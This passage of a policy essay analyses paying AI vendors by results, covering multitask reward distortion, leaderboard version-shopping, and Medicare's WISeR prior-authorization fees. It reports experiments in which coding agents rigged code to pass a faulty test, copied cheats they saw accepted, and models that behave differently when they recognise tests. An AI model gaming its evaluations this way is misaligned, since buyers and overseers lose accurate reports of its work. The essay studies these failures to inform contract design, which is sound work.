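The contrast is less sharp now than it was in 2018, because language models learn from human writing and usually follow many norms that nobody has spelled out for them. But a model has no career to lose and courts cannot fine it, so the threat of lost business affects it only through what the vendor does in response.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also pointed out that a human contractor has its own interests, while an AI system gets its objectives from its designers. The designer and the system therefore have no conflict in principle, but in practice the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, and the system pursues the stated reward much as a self-interested contractor would. A buyer has a further problem because the designer works for the vendor. The contract may omit something the buyer values, and the training reward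 may omit something in the contract.

One remedy from economics is to "sell the firm" to the agent by tying its reward to the success of the whole business. The reward for a system that labels photographs for a social network could also rise with the network's growth and fall with bad publicity. This resembles the contract that pays a contractor a fixed share of the value it creates, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to measure that value in time to set the reward.

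### The multitask model applied to AI agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested using Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to study AI systems. Wang and Huang (2026) have since done so formally in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the work has several qualities, that the evaluation scores only some of them, and that the AI agent responds to the score and has limited computation. They prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the unscored qualities and the buyer gets less than the best possible result.

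In the model, the agent's behavior partly follows the score and partly follows what the buyer really values. The alignment gap, *λ*, is the weight on the score. Wang and Huang use it to calculate a distortion index for each quality:

index for a scored quality = (λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true value) ÷ true value

index for an unscored quality = 1 − λ

Suppose a system answers the public's questions about benefits, and the agency values speed, politeness and accuracy equally, at 1 each. The evaluation gives speed a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1. It doesn't score accuracy, because checking the answers takes an expert. The alignment gap is one half. For speed, the index is

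(½ × 2 + ½ × 1) ÷ 1 = 1.5

Assume also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so quadrupling the effort doubles the quality. Since the agency values the qualities equally, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the square of each index. The agency would do best if the agent spent one-third of its effort on each quality.

| Quality | Reward weight | Index | Share of effort | Quality compared with an equal split |
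|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1.5 | 64% | 39% higher |
| Politeness | 1 | 1.0 | 29% | 7% lower |
| Accuracy | Not scored | 0.5 | 7% | 54% lower |

The index ranks the qualities correctly, but it doesn't reliably show which of them get too much effort. Wang and Huang state that a scored quality with an index above 1 receives more effort than it should. But if the weight on politeness rises to 1.1, its index becomes 1.05 and it still gets only 31 percent of the effort, because so much goes to speed.

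The theorem proves that distortion exists, but not that it is large. The same example shows that the size of the distortion depends heavily on the alignment gap.

| Alignment gap | Effort on speed, politeness and accuracy | Fall in accuracy | Fall in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40%, 33%, 27% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 64%, 29%, 7% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 78%, 22%, 0.2% | 92% | 19% |

With a small gap, the agency would hardly notice the loss. Even with a gap of one half, total value falls by only 7 percent. But the model adds the three qualities together, so speed and politeness can make up for a wrong answer. An agency that gives benefits advice would not accept that trade and would care much more about the 54 percent fall in accuracy.

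More computing power doesn't correct the imbalance. In this example, the shares stay the same whatever the budget, and the vendor would need about 4.7 times as much computation to reach the accuracy that an equal split of the original budget would have given. But effort on a scored quality sometimes improves an unscored one. If the evaluation rewarded coherent explanations, the extra reasoning might also make the answers more accurate. Wang and Huang accept that such links would reduce the distortion.

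Their second theorem concerns tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, because the system may use one tool's output badly in the next. If a fifth of the pairs interact, a system with 5 tools has at least 7 qualities and one with 50 tools has at least 295. An evaluator that checks one quality per tool therefore covers at most 71 percent of the qualities in the 5-tool system and 17 percent in the 50-tool system.

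This is a good reason to be careful about giving a system more tools than the buyer can monitor, but the calculation treats every quality as equally important. Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it reduces everything to one dimension. That doesn't follow, because a score equal to the total value to the buyer would give the agent exactly the right incentive, however many qualities went into it, though such a score is hard to find.

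A vendor that can inspect its own reward model can calculate the index before deployment. The buyer usually can't see that model. It knows the weights in its own fee formula, but would have to estimate how the system responds by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. The alignment gap is harder to estimate because the buyer would have to compare how the system behaves when it is and isn't being evaluated. Models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them, as *Every Model Cheats* points out, so good test results may not predict how the system behaves in use.

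### Do AI systems respond to incentives?

The model assumes that AI agents respond to the score. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a similar assumption in a two-agent game. An agent could answer a simple question and keep a reward for itself, or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a hidden hazard in its partner's task. Helping was worthwhile only if the agent's share of the team's reward was at least 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent should start helping at a share of 0.45.

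OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this formula almost exactly. Across nine fees, the share at which it switched was on average within 0.013 of the prediction. Other models often helped even when helping lowered their own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46 percent of such decisions and Claude Fable 5 in 98 percent, although both had calculated the payoffs correctly. The economic model of a self-interested contractor therefore describes some AI systems very well and others badly, so a buyer can't assume that every system has the same alignment gap.

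A vendor that trains its system on exactly what the buyer values may still not close the gap, because alignment methods usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces a slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time, for a user who values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Rewarding the model by those values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23 percent. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69 percent.

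If the rewards are too extreme, though, the model may start to hack them, so Wang and colleagues limited their size. Choosing the reward that produces the best behavior is therefore a technical decision that depends on the model. A contract that dictated the training reward would probably do harm. Specifying results instead leaves that choice to the people who can test it.

### Choosing the best score on a public leaderboard

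The clearest evidence on how vendors behave comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical formula turns the votes into scores. Vendors receive no fee for a high score, but it brings publicity and can influence buyers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. The version on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

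To measure how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Chance can easily explain the gap between the identical copies, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. But a vendor that publishes only its best score benefits from chance. With 27 identical copies and that margin, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

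LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new votes came in. It also said that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping companies find their best model was good. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

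LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, and choosing a better version isn't gaming. But new votes from the same kind of voter can't show whether the vendor has chosen a version that suits the leaderboard and is no better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that when the share of Arena data in a model's training data rose from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The size of the gain may therefore not apply to the leaderboard, but the pattern is the one the multitask model predicts.

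Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. That is a reason for caution about their description of the leaderboard's motives, but it doesn't affect the two scores for identical copies, which LMArena accepts were within the margin of error. Choosing which version counts is much like what the job-training centers did when they chose which year to report an unemployed trainee in. An AI vendor can do it faster and more cheaply, because producing another version takes much less time than training another group of people.

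### Agents that copied an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on the AI systems themselves, covering 17 experiments on AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited agents from rigging their code to pass the tests and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the problem.

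When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automated check had accepted or rejected it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. Telling them in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when they worked alone. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. The sentence works much like a payment rule, since it states what the evaluator will accept. Contractors for the Italian utility Acea did better work when it announced its scoring rule, but they could pass most of the checks honestly, whereas Vaid's agents couldn't. Targets that honest work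 can't reach may therefore be especially dangerous for a buyer of AI services.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheating agent, which cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82 percent if it was marked as accepted.

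Cheating also carried over to new work, though not always. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In larger networks of 256 agents, where nobody labeled any work as accepted, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

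The results differed by model. The 94 percent figure comes from GPT-5.6 Luna. For a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tasks were all programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the study can't show how often a system at work would start cheating. It does show that the same system can behave very differently once it has evidence of what the evaluator accepts.

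Human contractors also learn from what officials accept, as with the redirected F-35 fees, but such lessons take months or years to spread. If a vendor's agents share a record of approved work, a mistaken approval could affect thousands of later tasks before anyone reviews the first one.

### What a buyer can test

A buyer can examine an AI system in ways no human contractor would allow. It can run the system on thousands of cases the vendor has never seen, repeat the same case many times, and give identical copies slightly different instructions.

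Suppose a system gets 80 percent of cases right. A test on 50 cases measures that rate to within about 11 percentage points, and a test on 4,000 cases to within about 1.2 points. Larger tests are also more likely to reveal rare faults. If the system cheats on one case in 200, a reviewer who correctly checks 50 cases has a 22 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 cases, the chance is over 99 percent.

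The effect of an incentive fee was almost impossible to isolate in defense contracts, because nobody could observe the same shipyard building the same ship with and without one. Identical copies of an AI system make that kind of comparison possible. Vaid changed one sentence or one label, kept everything else the same and counted how many agents cheated. An agency could test a fee rule in the same way by including it in the instructions to one set of copies and leaving it out for another. This would show how the system responds to the rule, but not how the vendor's managers would respond.

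The same method makes cream skimming easier to detect. The National JTPA Study needed random assignment and an 18-month wait to estimate how people would have fared without training. An agency can give two AI systems the same easy and hard cases and compare the results within days, so neither vendor gains by choosing which cases it handles.

Changing the test conditions can also reveal that a high score came from a shortcut. In one of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1. The agent team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of agents that checked for the hidden hazard fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The game had always placed the hazard on the option that looked most valuable, so the agents could succeed by avoiding that option. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke the link between hazards and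 apparent value, and to zero when the hazard was always on the option that looked least valuable.

Buyers can review how the AI system did the work as well as whether it passed, whereas a human contractor's employees don't leave a record of every step they take. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had too many test records for people to read them all, so it used AI models to search them. Staff then confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, though the search may have missed some.

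These advantages have limits. Establishing the right answer to each test case can be expensive for legal or medical work. The vendor may also update the system after the test. And repeated testing can't show whether a patient recovered, because the buyer can only rerun the system's decision. That is a problem for any program that pays AI vendors by results in health care, as Medicare's pilot does.

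### Which older lessons still hold

The findings about the contractor's business apply to AI vendors with little change. An AI vendor still knows its costs better than the buyer does, so it can pad a cost target, and officials who depend on its cooperation can score it too generously. The ratchet effect may be stronger. If the cost of running a system is falling quickly and the buyer resets the price every year, the vendor has a reason to delay a cheaper version until just after the reset.

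Multitask distortion also applies to AI vendors, but its cause is partly different. A truck mechanic neglects prevention because his time is limited. A vendor can run more copies of its system, so hours matter less, but its engineers' time is still limited, and training on one measure can change how the system handles everything else. Splitting a job between two human firms keeps the incentives on one from affecting the other, but splitting it between two AI vendors may not if both built their products on the same underlying model.

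Deterrence is weaker because the threat of prison or a lost contract can frighten a manager into watching the system more closely but can't deter the system directly. An automated service also has fewer employees who might expose cheating, as insiders helped to do at USIS and Balfour Beatty. Vaid's honest agents did post warnings, but only to their teammates, and the warnings often failed once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

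Independent data matter even more for AI systems than for human contractors, because every copy of a system can have the same fault. A clerk who enters repair requests late distorts the figures for one base, while a system that marks inquiries as resolved too early can do so in every office that uses it, starting on the same day. Comparing offices' results won't reveal the errors because they will look consistent, so the agency would have to ask callers whether their inquiries were resolved.

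## Early cases of AI vendors paid by results

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, pays six technology companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse requests for care. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company assigned to each state. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model and plans to run it through 2031.

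WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. About half of the 67 million people in Medicare have this coverage, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Private insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that doctors must get approval before giving a treatment, but traditional Medicare had rarely required it. CMS chose treatments it considered vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It encouraged the companies to use AI in their reviews. Sixty-six companies applied, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

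Regional contractors normally process Medicare claims. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that CMS pays them based on the cost of their reviews. Refusing a claim earns them nothing extra, but it is the only way a WISeR vendor earns a fee.

### How a vendor earns its fee

A doctor in a pilot state can ask the vendor for approval before treating a patient. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the vendor refuses, the doctor can correct and resubmit the request as often as necessary. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

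CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the fee for refusing a request:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- **Regional benchmark:** the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient had the treatment, including most other services billed for the same day but not the patient's own share of the cost.
- **Discount:** the proportion of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, before the pilot began.
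- **Quality multiplier:** 100 percent if the vendor earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent if it earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent if it earns less.

For a hypothetical treatment with a benchmark of $2,500, a 4 percent discount reduces the benchmark to $2,400, and the vendor's quarter of that is $600. The vendor would receive $570 with a middling quality score and $540 with a poor one. If the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS uses the actual bill instead of the benchmark.

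This formula avoids some of the problems that defense officials had with cost targets. The vendor can't pad the benchmark, because CMS calculates it from Medicare claims. CMS also adjusts old claims to current Medicare prices, so the vendor doesn't profit when Medicare cuts the price of a treatment. The ratchet effect is small, because a vendor that refuses many requests this quarter doesn't face a harder target next quarter.

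The discount is less well designed. Suppose doctors make 100 requests, and the regional contractor would have denied four of them anyway. The WISeR vendor refuses 20, including those four, so it has added only 16 refusals. But CMS takes 4 percent off the fee for each of the 20, so it pays the vendor for the equivalent of 19.2 refusals. The discount is probably small for most treatments, because the regional contractors review few claims before paying them, and a smaller discount means a smaller overpayment.

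CMS also counts the whole benchmark as a saving even if Medicare then pays for another treatment for the patient. A patient who can't get a $2,500 procedure may need $1,000 of other care, which reduces Medicare's saving but not the vendor's fee.

The fee also depends on what the doctor does after a refusal. The table applies the guide's stated rules to the $2,500 treatment.

| What happens | Vendor's fee |
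|---|---|
| The vendor approves the request | $0 |
| The vendor refuses, and the doctor gives up | $600 |
| The vendor refuses, and the doctor resubmits after 60 days and gets approval | $0 |
| The vendor refuses, and the doctor asks again after 150 days and gets approval | $600 |
| The vendor refuses, and the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0, after repaying any fee already received |

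In the 150-day case, the vendor keeps its fee for the first refusal even though Medicare pays for the treatment in the end, because CMS treats a request made more than 120 days after the first decision as a new one. The same seems to happen if the patient goes to a different doctor, because CMS counts a request as a resubmission only if it comes from the same doctor or supplier.

### When a wrongful refusal stops paying

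CMS argues that its payment rules discourage vendors from refusing care that Medicare should cover. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists these safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit without limit, and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.
- The vendor receives only one fee per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and bears the cost of every review.
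- CMS withholds the fee, or takes it back, if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.
- CMS audits the vendor's decisions and scores their accuracy and timeliness.
- CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor that performs badly.

The clinician's review should stop some bad refusals, but the clinician works for the vendor. EFF also points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them. Despite the limit of one fee, the vendor could apparently earn a second for another refusal more than 120 days after the first.

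How well the other safeguards work depends on costs that CMS has not published. Suppose a clinician's review of a refusal costs the vendor $60, and dealing with a challenge costs another $120. Suppose also that a doctor who challenges a wrongful refusal always wins. If *r* is the share of wrongful refusals that doctors challenge, the vendor's average profit on each one is

profit = (1 − r) × fee − $60 − r × $120

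It reaches zero when

r = (fee − $60) ÷ (fee + $120)

| Benchmark for the treatment | Fee | Share that doctors must overturn before wrongful refusals stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $60 | 0% |
| $500 | $120 | 25% |
| $2,500 | $600 | 75% |
| $10,000 | $2,400 | 93% |

Making the vendor pay for resubmissions encourages it to decide correctly the first time, as CMS says, but this works well only for cheap treatments. A vendor that wrongly refuses a $250 treatment can at best break even. On a $10,000 treatment, doctors would have to overturn more than nine in ten wrongful refusals before the vendor lost money on them.

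Appeals are unlikely to get the rate that high. A doctor can't appeal the refusal itself, and has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied before appealing. For an implanted device, that means buying and implanting it with no assurance of payment. Most doctors with a good case will presumably resubmit instead, so it matters a lot whether the refusal explains what was wrong. The formula adds no penalty for a successful appeal, which costs the vendor only its fee and the expense of dealing with the appeal.

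Audits affect the fee through the quality multiplier, and even the worst score lowers the fee by only 10 percent, as EFF complained. For example, a vendor might make 1,000 correct refusals a quarter and earn $600,000. If it starts refusing valid requests and its quality score falls to the lowest band, it loses $60,000 on the correct refusals. Each wrongful refusal that stands brings in $540 and costs $60 to review, so 125 of them would make up the loss. Any more would be profitable, and the score could not reduce the fee further.

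The guide doesn't specify how many refusals CMS will audit. If CMS's only penalty were to take back the fee for each wrongful refusal its auditors found, it would have to audit 90 percent of the unchallenged refusals of the $2,500 treatment to make the wrongful ones unprofitable. If it audited 10 percent, it would have to charge the vendor $5,400 for each wrongful refusal it found.

The threat of removal probably deters vendors more than anything in the formula, because a removed vendor would lose a contract that could run until 2031 and the chance to win more states if CMS expands the pilot. CMS also has time to catch mistakes, because it waits at least 120 days after each quarter ends before it settles the bill. It can pay half the expected amount in advance, which it then subtracts from the final payment.

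### What the fee encourages vendors to neglect

The obvious risk is that vendors will refuse too many requests. The multitask model also predicts that they will neglect work that earns no fee, and WISeR requires a lot of it. Vendors must approve valid requests promptly, send decision letters, run a website where doctors can submit requests, and explain the rules. The quality score is the only part of the formula that penalizes them for doing this work badly.

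Some of this work even reduces the vendor's income. If the vendor teaches doctors which patients qualify, they will send fewer requests that it can refuse. A clear decision letter helps a doctor correct the request, which can cost the vendor its fee.

Delay is a less direct result of the fee. A vendor has no reason to build up a backlog deliberately, because it earns nothing while a request sits in a queue. Stalling after a doctor has resubmitted a request doesn't protect the fee either, because the 120-day limit depends on when the doctor sends the request, not when the vendor answers it. But each valid request the vendor approves costs money to process and brings in no fee, so the vendor has little reason to hire enough staff to clear the queue.

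From July 2026, CMS will let doctors become exempt from review for at least a year if they have made at least 10 requests and had 90 percent of them approved. The exemption gives vendors one good reason to leave careful doctors alone, because reviewing them is rarely worth much. On the $2,500 treatment, a vendor would earn at most $60 per request on average, before the cost of the reviews. But the vendor's own decisions determine whether a doctor reaches 90 percent, and two refusals out of ten requests are enough to prevent the exemption.

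### The first three months

The released records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March 2026. The table summarizes the letters, based on Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Vendor and state | What CMS complained about | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
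| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews; it had met deadlines since February 28 |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its website for requests still wasn't working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month | No written reply in the release |

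CMS told Innovaccer to produce a corrective plan and threatened to withhold its payments. Officials responded to the bad service within weeks, much faster than the armed services caught Balfour Beatty's false repair records. This was partly because the failures were easy to see and doctors who had received no letter complained.

Most of these problems look more like the result of a rushed launch than of an attempt to earn fees. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. Zyter joined about a month later than the others and blamed the short preparation time. Missing letters delayed approvals as well as refusals, and Zyter gained nothing from that.

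Innovaccer's case points even more clearly to the launch. According to EFF, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the start that its software would not be fully working or fully tested. Although vendors earn no fees for approving requests, Innovaccer said it would approve every one until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay.

Virtix's record fits the financial incentive better. It refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and Virtix and one other vendor together refused more than 20,000. Its incomplete letters would also have made it harder for doctors to correct their requests, which would suit a vendor trying to protect its fees. But faulty software could also have produced those letters, and CMS's letter doesn't establish the cause.

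A high refusal rate doesn't prove the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected many patients didn't need them. A vendor may also refuse a request because paperwork is missing, and in the first weeks of a new process, a lot of doctors will have sent the wrong documents. To judge Virtix's rate, CMS would need to know how many of Virtix's refusals doctors later overturned, and what independent clinicians thought of a random sample of the rest.

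The letters also don't show what happened to individual patients, or whether any lost care they needed. The most detailed public figures on patients come from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. They had also hired staff to handle the paperwork.

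The survey covered only sixteen hospitals. Hospitals also have an interest in describing the pilot as a failure, because they lose money when Medicare refuses a procedure. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the survey in a critical report. But CMS's own records support the complaint about delays. One status report described a request left unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF, and doctors in Ohio wrote that patients waited weeks in severe pain.

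*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients in other pilot states also complained, and some called the trial "horrendous". Federal health officials told Tahir that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs. That may well be true, but it is an argument for reviewing requests, which CMS could do without paying the reviewer to refuse them.

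Comparing cheap and expensive treatments could help separate the fee's effect from that of the rushed start. Bad software should affect both about equally, but the fee makes wrongful refusals far more profitable on expensive treatments. If clinicians who don't know the vendor's decision find many more wrongful refusals among expensive treatments, and the gap persists after the software problems end, the fee is a likely cause. Harder medical questions could produce a similar gap, so CMS should also look at how reviewers with no stake in the outcome handle the same cases.

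### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The best evidence on how the pilot has affected care comes from an October 2026 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They used electronic health records to compare the pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15 percent less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20 percent less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

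The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. The table gives the raw changes from the research letter, as reported in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The last column divides the pilot states' level after the change by the level elsewhere.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
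|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 18% lower |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | 19% lower |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | 7% lower |

The difference for the services left out was not statistically significant, and Levin-Scherz took this as a sign that prior authorization caused the drop in the targeted services. That is probably right for most of the drop. But if the 7 percent difference was real and its cause also affected the targeted services, the pilot's own effect would be closer to 13 percent. On the other hand, the records include patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot didn't cover, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger than the averages suggest.

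The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three. Some patients may have received their treatment late, once the vendors had cleared their backlogs. Doctors may also have learned how to document their requests, and Barnett thought they were adapting quickly. Exemptions can't explain the change, because they didn't start until July.

Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS pays the same fee for a refused injection whether or not the patient needed it, unless somebody overturns the refusal.

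The study also couldn't separate treatments that vendors refused from treatments that doctors never requested. The difference matters because Medicare benefits when a vendor persuades doctors to stop requesting poor treatments, but doesn't pay the vendor for it. Suppose 100 patients used to have the $2,500 treatment and now 85 do. If the vendor refused ten of the other 15 and doctors didn't request the remaining five, Medicare saves $37,500 and pays fees of $6,000. It pays nothing for the five treatments that doctors didn't request, although the prospect of review may have discouraged them from asking.

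The total savings may be modest at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that the targeted services make up a small share of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and most of the growth in that spending came from higher prices, which refusing requests doesn't lower. CMS has separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, so if spending on them falls, it will have to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the vendors' reviews.

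### Medicare's earlier auditors on commission

Medicare paid private firms a share of the savings before WISeR. Its recovery audit contractors look for payments that Medicare should not have made and keep a percentage of what they recover. In a 2024 study of this program, the economist Maggie Shi found that the government saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, not from money the auditors recovered. Shi found no evidence that the affected patients had worse health as a result.

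This is the best reason not to assume that the drop in treatments under WISeR has harmed patients. It shows that reviewers on commission can save a lot of money, and that much of the care they discourage may have had little value.

But the recovery auditors could do only limited harm to any single patient, because they reviewed care after the patient had received it. A wrong decision cost the hospital money. Under WISeR, most wrong decisions come before treatment, and the patient may go without it. A hospital that has already provided the care also has a strong reason to appeal, because it has a bill to recover. A doctor refused under WISeR has lost only the chance to do the procedure, and the patient may not know how to contest the refusal.

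The pilot's second route is closer to the recovery audits, because the doctor treats first and bills afterward, so the vendor reviews care the patient has already had. CMS could compare how often doctors overturn refusals on the two routes. If doctors challenge far fewer of the refusals that come before treatment, that would suggest some wrongful refusals go uncorrected, though the patients on the two routes may differ.

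### Still running in December 2026

In May 2026 GAO decided that CMS should have sent the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the pilot took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the submission requirement didn't apply to it. GAO disagreed because the new reviews could change which claims Medicare pays and so affected the rights of doctors and patients. GAO did not examine whether the vendors' refusals were correct.

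Opponents in Congress have not stopped the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

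That law expires on December 11, 2026, and the next spending bill could still cut off the money. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program. A vendor that expects the pilot to end soon has less reason to protect its reputation with CMS, so the threat of removal deters it less.

If the pilot continues, CMS may add more companies, regions and treatments. A planning document from June 2025 listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, according to EFF. Under the current formula, a vendor would earn more for refusing the more expensive of these services. Patients who needed them urgently would have little time to get a wrong refusal reversed.

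## Writing an AI contract that is harder to game

WISeR's vendors earn a fee only when they refuse a request. Another federal agency might try to avoid a bias toward refusal by paying its AI vendor for every decision, approval or denial. Suppose it pays $20 for each benefit claim that the vendor's system closes within five days, as long as at least 95 percent of the closures are correct. The vendor counts the closures and measures their accuracy itself.

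In this example, 100,000 claims arrive each quarter, and the vendor spends $12 processing each one. For 80,000 of them, the vendor has all the papers it needs within five days. The other 20,000 depend on a letter from a doctor or employer that takes longer to arrive. The system decides correctly 97 percent of the time when it has all the papers and half the time when it guesses without them.

### The cheapest ways to earn the fee

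An honest vendor waits for the missing letters. It earns $1.6m on the quick claims and nothing on the slow ones. It spends $1.2m on all the claims together, so its profit is $400,000. A vendor whose system guesses on day five collects $2m and makes a profit of $800,000. The agency pays this second vendor a quarter more and gets 12,400 wrong decisions instead of 3,000.

The vendor could also hand the slow claims back to the agency's staff. That would save the vendor $240,000 in processing costs and raise its profit to $640,000.

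The accuracy condition doesn't prevent any of this, because the vendor decides what counts as an error. If the vendor counts only decisions that claimants complain about, a system that approves every doubtful claim will look almost perfect. The vendor could also start timing claims late, or close a claim as "incomplete", invite the person to apply again and collect $20 twice.

If the vendor's engineers keep the version with the most on-time closures, they may end up with one that guesses, even if nobody planned it. For a fifth of the claims, the contract also requires something that honest work can't deliver, as Vaid's faulty tests did.

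### Paying less for speed

The agency can split the payment into $12.80 for every claim the vendor decides, however long that takes, and a $4 bonus for each decision made within five days. The honest vendor still receives $1.6m. But guessing on a slow claim now gains the vendor $4 instead of $20, so guessing on all the slow claims adds $80,000 to its profit instead of $400,000. Handing them back now costs it $16,000.

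This follows the multitask model's advice to pay a smaller bonus when measured work displaces unmeasured work. The support for that advice is mostly theoretical. With the smaller bonus, the vendor will spend at most $4 to bring a claim within the five days, down from $20, which is a real loss if claimants urgently need the money.

The agency could instead start counting the five days when the last paper arrives, which would make the target reachable. But the vendor could then delay the start by asking for papers it doesn't need, so the agency would have to list the papers each kind of claim requires.

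A smaller bonus also doesn't reduce what the vendor gains by cutting its own costs. If the vendor drops a $2 identity check, it keeps the $2 whatever the bonus is. The agency can prevent that only by examining the decisions.

### Minimum standards before any bonus

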